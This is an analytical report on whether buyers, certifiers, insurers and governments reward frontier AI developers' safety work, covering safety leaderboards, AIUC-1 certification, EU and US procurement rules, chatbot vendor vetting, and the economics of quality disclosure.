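Microsoft Foundry, a service on which businesses choose and run AI models, has shown safety rankings since June 2025. Liu (2025), in *Start your Trustworthy AI Development with Safety Leaderboards in Azure AI Foundry*, presents them as a way for customers to weigh safety alongside quality, cost and speed. Customers see a list of the safest models, five lists for particular risks, and a chart that plots safety against quality. A bank could use the chart to find the best-performing model above its own safety threshold. Buyers see the rankings while drawing up a shortlist, when hardly any of them have opened a system card.

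Microsoft bases the scores on tests it runs itself, not on the developers' cards. It mainly uses HarmBench, a set of requests for harmful help with things like cybercrime or chemical weapons. It calls the share of requests the model complies with the "attack success rate", although it makes the requests plainly, without any attack techniques. A model that refuses a plain request might still comply with a disguised one. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page also marks the benchmark as saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models well. So the main ranking is probably least useful for comparing the models that large companies are most likely to consider.

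Another list ranks models lower the more knowledge they show of biological, chemical and cyber threats. Microsoft's quality score, however, includes a test that rewards knowledge of chemistry. A drug company that needs this knowledge might reasonably want a model from the bottom of the safety list.

Microsoft acknowledges that no single benchmark can capture a model's safety and that these scores could overstate or understate it. It also turns off its content filters for the HarmBench runs, so a customer who keeps them on would get a safer product than the ranking indicates.

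Microsoft doesn't report whether the rankings change which models customers deploy. It is in a good position to find out, because customers can view a model's results and deploy it from the same catalogue.

Microsoft states in a separate note on its safety evaluations that it has evaluated the models it sells directly, but not the others it offers, including Anthropic's. An insurer that gets Claude through Foundry therefore still has to rely on Anthropic's account or run its own tests. Some buyers may not realize this and assume that a cloud company has checked every model it offers.

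### Ratings for compliance teams

RiskRubric.ai, a rating service for security teams, reads model cards on the buyer's behalf. It gives each model an overall grade from A to F, with separate grades for transparency, reliability, security, privacy, safety and reputation. Sima (2025) says in *Announcing RiskRubric.ai* that the idea came from security teams whose approvals of new models were holding up engineers. At launch the service covered more than 40 models and tested each with over 1,000 reliability prompts and 200 adversarial prompts.

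The card probably counts mostly towards transparency, for which RiskRubric checks published data sources, training disclosures and licence terms. If so, writing frankly about a model's weaknesses would do little to raise its overall grade, and the buyer might never hear about those weaknesses.

Credo AI, which sells software for managing AI risk, rates models for a particular use. This avoids a weakness of the AI Safety Index, which grades whole companies. According to *Which Models Work Best for Your Enterprise AI Use Case* (Shattuck, 2025), the buyer first rules out models that don't meet its security, compliance and infrastructure requirements. Credo AI then scores the rest on capability, safety, affordability and speed, giving more weight to the benchmarks most relevant to the planned use.

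In the second step, a model can make up for poor safety with other strengths. If a buyer weights the four scores equally, a model with 9 out of 10 for capability, affordability and speed but 5 for safety averages 8.0. That beats a model with 9 for safety, 8 for capability and 7 for both affordability and speed, which averages 7.75. A buyer who wants to prevent this has to set a minimum safety score in the first step.

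Credo AI describes the scores as a prototype from a programme whose projects may become products or disappear. Neither Sima nor Shattuck names a customer that chose a different model because of a rating. Both were announcing something new, so they had little time to collect examples, but they had good reason to mention any they knew of.

### AIUC-1 and AI insurance

Insurers could reward safety financially more directly than a rating can. If an insurer has to pay for an AI agent's mistakes, it has reason to charge careless companies more. A co-founder of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) told Fortune (2025) that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk". For insurance to reward frontier developers, premiums would have to depend on which model a company's agent uses.

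AIUC runs AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. *Response to Consultation*, AIUC's July 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board (an international body that monitors the financial system), explains how certification works. Accredited outside auditors examine the applicant's controls, and AIUC repeatedly tests the agent. AIUC then reviews the results and issues the certificate.

UiPath, which makes software for automating office work, obtained AIUC-1 certification after an audit by the firm Schellman, according to *UiPath secures landmark AIUC-1 certification for AI agents* (Tarre, 2026). Customers can look up the certification in Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for UiPath* (2026), which gives the version of the standard and describes it as involving quarterly red-teaming and yearly reviews of controls.

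The certificate covers the finished agent, including the tools and permissions that UiPath gave it. AIUC argues that model cards and system cards "may inform due diligence" but can't show that a bank has configured a particular system safely. AIUC discloses that it profits when companies pay for outside assurance, but its argument is sound because a model developer can't test an agent that its customer hasn't built yet.

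Certification may still require some of a developer's safety documents. According to the compliance software company Aguardic, two controls require a company to have its model developer's documentation of tests for cyber risks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. If Aguardic has described the standard correctly, this is a rare commercial use for the catastrophic-risk chapter of a system card. A company might struggle to get certified if it built its agent on a model whose developer reported no such tests. DeepSeek, for example, reported none for biological and chemical risks with R1.

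But a company could perhaps satisfy such a control just by keeping the developer's card on file. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* says the standard's checks on model developers cover data handling, personal data, security and compliance, which are the usual subjects of a vendor review.

The clearest example of a safety assessment affecting a business deal comes from the voice-AI company ElevenLabs. According to Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance*, the company claims to have the first insurance policy backed by AIUC-1, and the policy covers agents that its customers deploy. ElevenLabs says the certification tests, which include more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures, enabled insurers to offer the policy. However, the tests assessed ElevenLabs' own product. The case would be more relevant to frontier developers if ElevenLabs' premium had changed when it switched to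 a different underlying model.

In health care, certification could make companies read the card themselves. When a HITRUST assessment covers AI security, HITRUST requires an organisation using an outside AI model in a live application to review the model card before deployment. An assessor then checks a sample of models for evidence of this review. The duty falls on the application's provider, and a hospital that buys the application could rely on the provider's certificate. But HITRUST doesn't specify what in a card should rule a model out, so a company could pass without the review changing any of its decisions.

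### The EU's documentation duty

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give information to companies that intend to build AI systems on those models. Developers that sign the accompanying code of practice commit to keeping their documentation up to date and giving the relevant parts to those companies. They must also give the documentation to the EU's AI Office on request.

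This channel passes on the developer's own account more directly than the others. It could help with a problem seen in American cities, where small suppliers couldn't answer questions about training data because they had built their products on GPT-4. A European software company in the same position now has a legal basis for asking the developer. It can ask before it chooses a model, because the duty extends to companies that only intend to build on one.

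The developer's duty extends only to the software company, however. An insurer that buys a finished claims assistant has no right to the developer's documentation under this rule, and must rely on the software company to have read it and to answer questions about it. If the insurer builds its own assistant on the model, it can probably ask the developer for the documentation.

The documents can help a software company choose between developers that all have to provide them only if the company compares the contents and finds a difference that matters for its product. Outsiders might not notice this happening, because developers can share the information privately and software companies seldom explain why they switched models.

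### CAISI and federal purchasing

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the government's main point of contact with AI companies on testing. It measures how capable and secure leading models are, and it has published some of its results, including a September 2025 evaluation that found DeepSeek's models less capable and less secure than leading American ones. Private companies can use published results, but not those the government keeps secret, such as the results of the National Security Agency's classified review of Grok.

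In March 2026, CAISI agreed to help GSA, the federal purchasing agency, test models on GSA's USAi platform. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) says the two will develop ways to measure performance, security and functionality in the work that agencies actually do. They also plan guidelines for tests before deployment and tools for checking performance afterwards. GSA adds that CAISI will help it choose and interpret benchmarks, and that other agencies will get checklists for their own evaluations.

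Advice on interpreting benchmarks may be the most useful part of CAISI's guidance, since city employees had nobody to tell them which scores were good enough. A federal official with the guidance might do better, at least if it includes thresholds for particular uses.

Many agencies could benefit, because GSA designed USAi partly to let them try models before deciding what to buy. More than 25 agencies were using it by June 2026, and GSA planned to add 16 by the end of the year (Bordoloi, 2026, *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies*).

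Neither NIST nor GSA mentions system cards in its announcement, though the White House's M-26-04 memorandum requires agencies to request a model, system or data card. The announcements also don't commit any agency to rejecting a model that tests badly. GSA kept Grok off USAi largely because of safety concerns but let agencies continue to buy it. Better tests will have a limited effect on purchases as long as officials can ignore the results.

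### Chatbots that vet suppliers

Chatbots could remove one of the main obstacles to using system cards, their length. The insurer could upload Anthropic's whole September card to a chatbot, ask its ten questions and get answers within minutes.

Many buyers already use chatbots to check suppliers. The AI Revenue Institute surveyed 521 Americans who make or influence business purchases (Channel Insider, *B2B Buyers Use AI to Vet Vendors, AIRI Research Finds*, August 2026). Of these, 62% said they use AI to check sales claims against public sources, and 56% said they had removed a supplier from consideration after AI found that its claims didn't match its capabilities. Channel Dive reports that more than three-quarters use AI to review suppliers' documentation.

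The institute's co-founders, Khali Henderson and Casey Freymuth, have a commercial interest in the subject of its survey. Both were also partners at BuzzTheory, a marketing consultancy. According to SalesTechStar's *BuzzTheory Launches AI RevX™ to Help B2B Brands Compete for AI Visibility* (2026), BuzzTheory sells a service that helps suppliers get AI tools to recommend them. This service is easier to sell the more suppliers worry about chatbots turning buyers against them. Neither Channel Insider nor Channel Dive reports that BuzzTheory paid for the survey.

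The survey also included only people who already used AI when buying, at organisations with at least 50 employees. Gartner (2026) found that 45% of 646 buyers had used AI in a recent purchase, while Forrester's *B2B Buyers Make Zero-Click Number One* puts the share at 94%. If 56% of AI users have dropped a supplier, that would be about 25% of all buyers by Gartner's figure and 53% by Forrester's. These estimates are rough because the surveys asked different people at different times.

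The wording makes the 56% sound more dramatic than it is. A buyer who dropped one supplier in fifty purchases counts as much as one who does it every month. The buyer might also have rejected that supplier anyway, since most companies on a shortlist lose. And if only the 62% who check sales claims with AI could have found a discrepancy, about nine in ten of them must have dropped a supplier because of one. That seems very high, so some respondents may have understood the question more loosely. Channel Dive says buyers dropped a supplier after AI pointed out a "shortcoming", which could just mean that the product was slow.

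Neither account mentions system cards, safety frameworks or external lab ratings. The respondents weren't necessarily buying AI, and "documentation" could mean a product manual or a security policy. The survey is decent evidence that a chatbot's assessment can lose a supplier a sale, but it doesn't show that safety documents contribute to that assessment.

Records of what buyers type into chatbots would be better evidence. *The B2B buyer journey with AI* (Poyar, 2026) analyses 27,374 prompts about buying software and AI products, supplied by Profound, which sells AI-search services. About 42% of them concerned AI coworkers, coding agents or AI customer support. Of all the prompts, 57% compared or evaluated specific products, so buyers already use chatbots for the kind of comparison that is hard to do by hand with system cards. Profound could search the prompts about AI products for "system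 card" or "safety" to find out how often buyers raise the subject.

A buyer who relies on a chatbot's summary of a card also has to catch the summary's mistakes. In a survey by HG Insights, which sells data to technology suppliers, 94% of buyers who used AI checked its research at least some of the time, but only 7% went straight to official sources such as the supplier's documentation. In a Gartner (2026) survey, 69% of buyers preferred to check what AI had told them with sales staff. A developer's sales staff can't provide an independent check on claims about its model, such as whether it is honest under pressure.

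Channel Dive reports that buyers most often use ChatGPT and Gemini to vet suppliers, so a company choosing between chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic may be using one candidate's product to evaluate all three. It could guard against bias by giving the same system cards and questions to a chatbot from each developer and checking the relevant passages wherever the answers differ.

For small purchases, some buyers don't check a chatbot's recommendation. Poyar recalls buying what Claude recommended for a technical project without considering other options or visiting the products' websites. If chatbots began to mention safety results unprompted, developers could gain or lose customers who had never heard of a system card. BuzzTheory, whose business depends on knowing what makes chatbots recommend a supplier, lists awards, certifications, customer results and clear prices among the signals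 it works on, but not safety tests.

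## How much the market can reward frontier safety work

Customers directly reward a developer's safety work when they learn about it and spend differently as a result. Very few such cases are documented among companies, cities, hospitals or federal agencies, so an estimate of the reward depends partly on why so few are documented.

### What missing evidence can show

Futurum Group's survey on the challenges of adopting AI had no question about system cards, so it provides no evidence that buyers ignore them.

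A search that finds no buyers using a rating is stronger evidence against wide use if wide use would probably have left a public trace. Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that many buyers use a particular rating and that hardly any do. If wide use had an 80% chance of producing a public example and a search finds none, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of wide use from 50% to about 17%. If that chance was 10%, the probability falls only to about 47%.

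The table applies this rule to four gaps in the evidence on AI buyers. Each row starts from a probability of 50%, and the chances in the middle column are rough guesses.

| Missing evidence | Chance that wide use would have produced it | Probability of wide use after finding none |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions of system cards in surveys that didn't ask about them | 0% | 50% |
| A company's public statement that a system card decided a purchase | 10% | 47% |
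| A public supplier questionnaire that names an external lab rating | 50% | 33% |
| A hospital, named by AMIA or California, that dropped or restricted a tool because of its model card | 80% | 17% |

The last row gets the highest chance because AMIA and California were both trying to save the hospital cards.

Failed searches of news and company blogs may not be independent evidence, since both could find nothing because companies keep their reasons for buying private. Failed searches also can't rule out light use. They could easily miss the 1% of large buyers who might study system cards, yet 1% of a very large market is a lot of money.

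### The direct reward

A simple formula gives the profit a developer earns because buyers read one of its safety documents:

**Direct reward = spending under review × share of reviews in which someone reads the document × share of those in which it is decisive × profit margin**

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one developer is a candidate in vendor reviews covering $10 billion of annual AI spending, with the same amount at stake in each review. Reviewers read the developer's system card in 5% of the reviews, the card is the reason the developer wins the sale in 10% of those, and the developer keeps 40% of the extra revenue as profit.

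$10 billion × 5% × 10% × 40% = $20 million

That would probably cover the cost of writing the card many times over. If a safety researcher costs $500,000 a year, it would also pay for 40 of them.

Published revenue puts some limits on the first factor. Anthropic alone took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, though some of that came from customers who never did a vendor review. A developer can calculate its own profit margin on extra sales. The share of reviews in which someone reads the system card is much less certain, but suppliers can see how often customers ask for one, and techUK's workshop concluded that customers rarely ask.

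The decisive share is the number least constrained by the evidence. Estimating it requires knowing what each buyer would have done without the card, and buyers may not know this themselves. The clearest cases come from American cities, and none of them involves a frontier system card. A decisive share anywhere from 0.5% to 25% seems possible, which would put the reward between $1 million and $50 million if the other invented numbers stay the same. If the share of reviews with a reader could also be anywhere from 1% to 20%, the range widens to between $200,000 and $200 million.

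Even this range may be too high, because a developer that reports a weakness in its system card may lose a buyer who would otherwise have bought the product. If the card wins the sale in six out of every ten decisive readings and loses it in four, the net gain is two sales instead of ten, and the $20 million falls to $4 million. Some decisive readings also don't change which supplier gets paid, as when a hospital restricts a sepsis alert but keeps the same record system.

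### The Hugging Face experiment

In November 2022, Liang and colleagues tested whether better documentation changes which models people choose, as reported in *What's documented in AI?*. They sampled 42 fairly popular models on Hugging Face that had no model card, or one of at most 100 words. A Hugging Face employee on the research team wrote a detailed card for each model. The cards averaged roughly 600 words and took about 40 minutes each to write.

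The team uploaded the cards in two batches a week apart. It compared each model's average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the upload, and did the same for 92 similar models that didn't get new cards. Subtracting the second group's change from the first group's removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups, such as growing interest in AI.

| Batch | Models with new cards | Change in their downloads (95% interval) | Change for models without new cards |
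|---|---|---|---|
| First | 26 | +2.2% (−1.5% to +5.9%) | +2.4% |
| Second | 16 | +29.0% (+10.6% to +47.5%) | No significant change |

The new cards made no visible difference in the first batch and a large one in the second. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This isn't very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell on November 24, within three weeks of both uploads, and the models without new cards were exposed to the same holiday. Chance is a more obvious explanation for the difference between the batches. In a group of 16, a single model whose downloads happened to triple would raise the average by 12.5 percentage points.

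*Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of the research, used a form of regression less sensitive to such outliers and still reported a "moderate effect". But it moved the experiment to the extended data and dropped it from the abstract.

If the 29% figure were right and applied to enterprise purchases, safety documents would matter a great deal. About 22% of the downloads after the change would have depended on the new card, compared with 0.5% of spending in the invented example (5% × 10%). But enterprise buyers rarely come across a card the way Hugging Face's visitors do. Model cards on the site also typically explain how to run the model, so some people may have downloaded a model because they learned how to use it, not because they read about its limitations.

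The experiment is also old, having ended within weeks of ChatGPT's release, before most companies had any process for buying language models. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) later examined 100 Hugging Face cards and found that over 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing needs, while more than 80% had nothing on interpretability (how people can understand the model's workings). It did not test whether the cards change anyone's choice.

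A cloud platform could run a much better experiment today by showing a one-page summary of each model's system card to only half of its business customers, then comparing which models the two groups deploy and how much they spend.

### Why silence should count against a seller

Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) showed that a market can collapse when sellers know more about quality than buyers do. In a version of its example with dollar prices, used cars are worth between $0 and $20,000 to their owners, with equal numbers at every value. Each car is worth 50% more to a buyer, so every sale could leave both sides better off, but buyers can't tell the cars apart.

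At a price of $10,000, owners offer only cars worth $10,000 or less to them. These cars are worth an average of $5,000 to their owners and $7,500 to buyers, so nobody pays $10,000. If the price drops to $7,500, owners withdraw the best remaining cars and the average falls again. The same happens at every price, so nobody sells a car.

The AI market hasn't collapsed, because buyers can test much of what they pay for. The problem is more serious for qualities that a trial doesn't reveal, such as how a model behaves in rare and dangerous situations. If a careful developer and a careless one sell models that seem equally good in a trial, they will get about the same price, even though only the careful one has paid for extra safety work. Akerlof also points out that when buyers judge a product by the average for its group, most of the return on quality goes to the group. One developer's careful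 testing may make companies more comfortable with AI in general, which also helps that developer's competitors.

Sellers with good products can try to prove their quality. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates this with a seller of boxed apples. A box can hold up to 100 apples, and the seller is not allowed to lie but can be vague. If the seller labels a box "at least six apples", a sensible buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". If the label is blank, the buyer assumes the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by stating the exact number, even when it is low.

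*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proves a similar result for a salesman who can withhold facts but not misstate them. If buyers can tell when he is holding something back, they assume the missing facts are bad, so he discloses everything that matters to the purchase.

By this logic, buyers should have treated the missing model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro as a sign of bad test results, and Google should have hurried to publish the card to reassure them. Developers would disclose without a law requiring it, and a lab with better safety results would always want buyers to see them.

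### When buyers don't read

Sellers in many real markets disclose much less than this. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, review the reasons and list the assumptions behind full disclosure. Several of them look weak for frontier AI:

| Condition for full disclosure | Whether it holds for enterprise buyers |
|---|---|
| Buyers notice the disclosure, or its absence | Often not, since few request the documents |
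| Buyers understand what they read | Doubtful for many purchasing staff |
| Buyers assume the worst about missing facts | No public sign of it when Google's card was late |
| Buyers can check the facts | Partly, because developers run most of the tests themselves |
| Sellers know their product's quality | Only in part, since tests can miss dangerous behaviour |
| Buyers will pay for any improvement in quality | Yes for reliability, but hardly at all for harms to strangers |

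The first three conditions fail most clearly if buyers don't read what developers publish. A developer can then withhold poor results without losing sales, and gains little by publishing good ones. Dranove and Jin note that restaurants seldom displayed their hygiene reports until regulators required it, although clean restaurants should have wanted to.

People can also be too trusting when they do notice that information is missing. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a game in which one player could share private information with another or withhold it. The informed players shared good news and withheld bad news. Many of the other players weren't suspicious enough when information was withheld, unless they got repeated feedback. An enterprise buyer may get such feedback about a model's factual errors every day, but gets almost none about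 catastrophic risk.

Milgrom mentions an outcome in which the buyer ignores every report and the seller therefore reports nothing useful, but dismisses it as unnatural because a buyer wouldn't ignore precise information that was free to use. A purchasing officer, however, would need about seven hours to read a system card, so ignoring it may be quite sensible.

The same paper considers a buyer who can absorb only a few facts. The seller shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer concludes that the rest are no better than the worst fact shown. Suppose a developer has ten safety scores and the buyer has time for three. The developer shows 95, 92 and 90, so the buyer knows only that the other seven are at most 90. Raising one of those seven from 20 to 80 would make the model safer without changing what the buyer sees, so the developer wouldn't earn anything for it.

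Some facts also take too long to explain. Grossman describes a doctor who would have to teach a patient four years of medicine to explain the value of the doctor's ulcer research. Saying "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world" is quicker, but the patient can't verify it. A frontier developer has a similar choice between publishing something like the 49 pages on alignment in Anthropic's September card and saying in a sales presentation that it takes safety seriously.

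A warranty can help when quality is hard to verify but failure is easy to see. A carmaker doesn't have to explain its engineering if it pays for breakdowns. An AI developer could offer to pay when its model sends a customer an incorrect letter, and an insurer could value that offer without reading a system card. But such a warranty would reward only the safety work that prevents the failures it covers, and no developer could credibly promise to pay for the damage from a pandemic.

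If buyers don't demand disclosure, governments can require it, as California and the European Union have begun to do. However, Dranove and Jin describe research on how such requirements can backfire. A drug company that has to publish every finding on side effects might run fewer studies, and a developer that has to publish every dangerous-capability result might likewise look for fewer dangerous capabilities. Sellers may also improve whatever they have to report and neglect the rest.

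### A warning from website seals

A buyer with no time to read could rely on a seal or certificate instead. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, found that a weak seal can be worse than no seal. The study examined TRUSTe, which let websites display a seal if they met its privacy standards. It used results from software that gave each website a new email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed the site's downloads on a test computer to look for spyware.

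*Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman's summary of the findings, reports that sites with TRUSTe's seal were about twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it (5.4% compared with 2.5%). BBBOnline, a competing seal with somewhat stricter rules, did seem to identify safer sites.

A seal should raise a buyer's confidence only if trustworthy companies are more likely to get it than untrustworthy ones. TRUSTe's standards for certifying websites largely repeated what the law and credit card companies already required, so untrustworthy sites could easily qualify, and they had the most to gain from looking safe. TRUSTe also earned its money from the sites it certified and had reportedly revoked only two certifications in ten years. Weak seals can survive because some users never learn that they are weak, and because users who learn slowly still remember the reputable companies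 that joined first.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings, replying that about 12% of applicants failed and that every certified site had to make changes before it received the seal. The tests also didn't match TRUSTe's rules exactly, since a site could send hundreds of emails a week without breaking those rules. And Edelman sat on the advisory board of SiteAdvisor, which supplied the test data. None of this explains why sites with the seal did worse than sites without it.

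The AI Safety Index avoids part of this problem because developers don't apply for their grades and are graded even if they decline to answer its survey. Certificates that suppliers seek and pay for deserve more suspicion, especially when few applicants fail.

### Harms that fall on other people

Even a buyer who fully understands a lab's safety documents may pay too little for frontier safety, because most victims of a severe accident or attack would have had no part in the purchase.

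If a developer cut the probability of a $100 billion disaster by 0.01 percentage points, or one in 10,000, it would save society $10 million on average. A buyer that would bear 0.1% of the loss would save only $10,000. Safety work costing $1 million would therefore be worthwhile for society, but no such buyer would pay for it alone.

The buyer may not pay even the $10,000. If the developer will do the work anyway, the buyer gets the same protection when it chooses a cheaper competitor. If the developer needs much more money to do the work, one buyer's $10,000 won't change its decision. Every other customer can reason the same way.

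Buyers have much better reasons to pay for protection against harms they would suffer themselves. If hidden instructions in a claim file could cost an insurer $5 million, a model that cuts the chance of this by one percentage point is worth $50,000 to it. The insurer gets this benefit only if it buys that model. Customers can therefore reward work to prevent prompt injection much more strongly than work to prevent biological weapons, even if the latter protects far more people.

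Better documents can't close this gap, because even a perfectly informed insurer would value the developer's $10 million benefit to society at $10,000 or less. In Akerlof's used-car market, by contrast, buyers would pay for a good car if they could recognise one.

### Other rewards for safety work

The direct reward leaves out several ways safety can increase revenue, the most familiar of which is through reputation. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) explains that economists have long seen brand names as a private way to make companies keep their promises without a court. Customers who feel cheated can stop buying, so a company with a valuable brand has a reason to keep its word. A brand can also affect far more reviews than the 5% in the invented example, because buyers can hear that a developer is careful without opening a document.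 Anthropic's prospectus treats the company's safety reputation as something it could lose, though only "to the extent" that the reputation attracts customers.

Reputation works best when failures are common enough for customers to notice. If careless work raises the yearly risk of a disaster from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000, the careless developer will almost certainly look as safe as the careful one for decades. Smaller incidents could expose the careless developer sooner, but customers have so far shown little sign of leaving developers that disclosed such incidents.

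Another reply is that safety and reliability overlap, as Anthropic's executives argue. Customers can pay for a more reliable model without opening a system card, so the formula could badly underestimate the revenue from work that improves both. The overlap is weaker for other safety work, such as safeguards against biological weapons.

Safety work may benefit a developer more through its staff than through its customers. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, so at least some valuable employees choose where to work partly on those grounds. In another invented example, a developer with a $5 billion payroll saves 2%, or $100 million a year, because people accept slightly lower pay to work somewhere they consider responsible. That is five times the $20 million from buyers who read the system card.

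Investors have a large stake in safety because a disaster could destroy the developer. If a company worth $500 billion would lose half its value after a $100 billion disaster, cutting the probability of that disaster by one in 10,000 is worth $25 million to shareholders and $10 million to society. Shareholders should therefore want the work done even if no customer cares. For much larger disasters, their incentive falls far short of the benefit to society. Cutting the probability of a $10 trillion disaster by the same amount saves society $1 billion, but it is worth at most $50 million to shareholders because they can't lose more than the company's $500 billion value. The incentive also depends on shareholders believing that the public could trace the disaster to their company.

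Regulators can act before anything goes wrong. Their staff can study safety documents as part of their job, and their authority doesn't depend on whether customers care. California's law requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, so a commitment can bind the company even if no buyer has read it.

Courts can make developers pay for harm to outsiders, though usually only after the harm has happened and only up to what the company can afford. They could also change what customers want by making them liable. If a buyer had to pay for 10% of the damage from the $100 billion disaster, instead of the 0.1% it would otherwise bear, cutting the probability by one in 10,000 would be worth $1 million to that buyer. The buyer would then have a much better reason to read the chapter on catastrophic risks.
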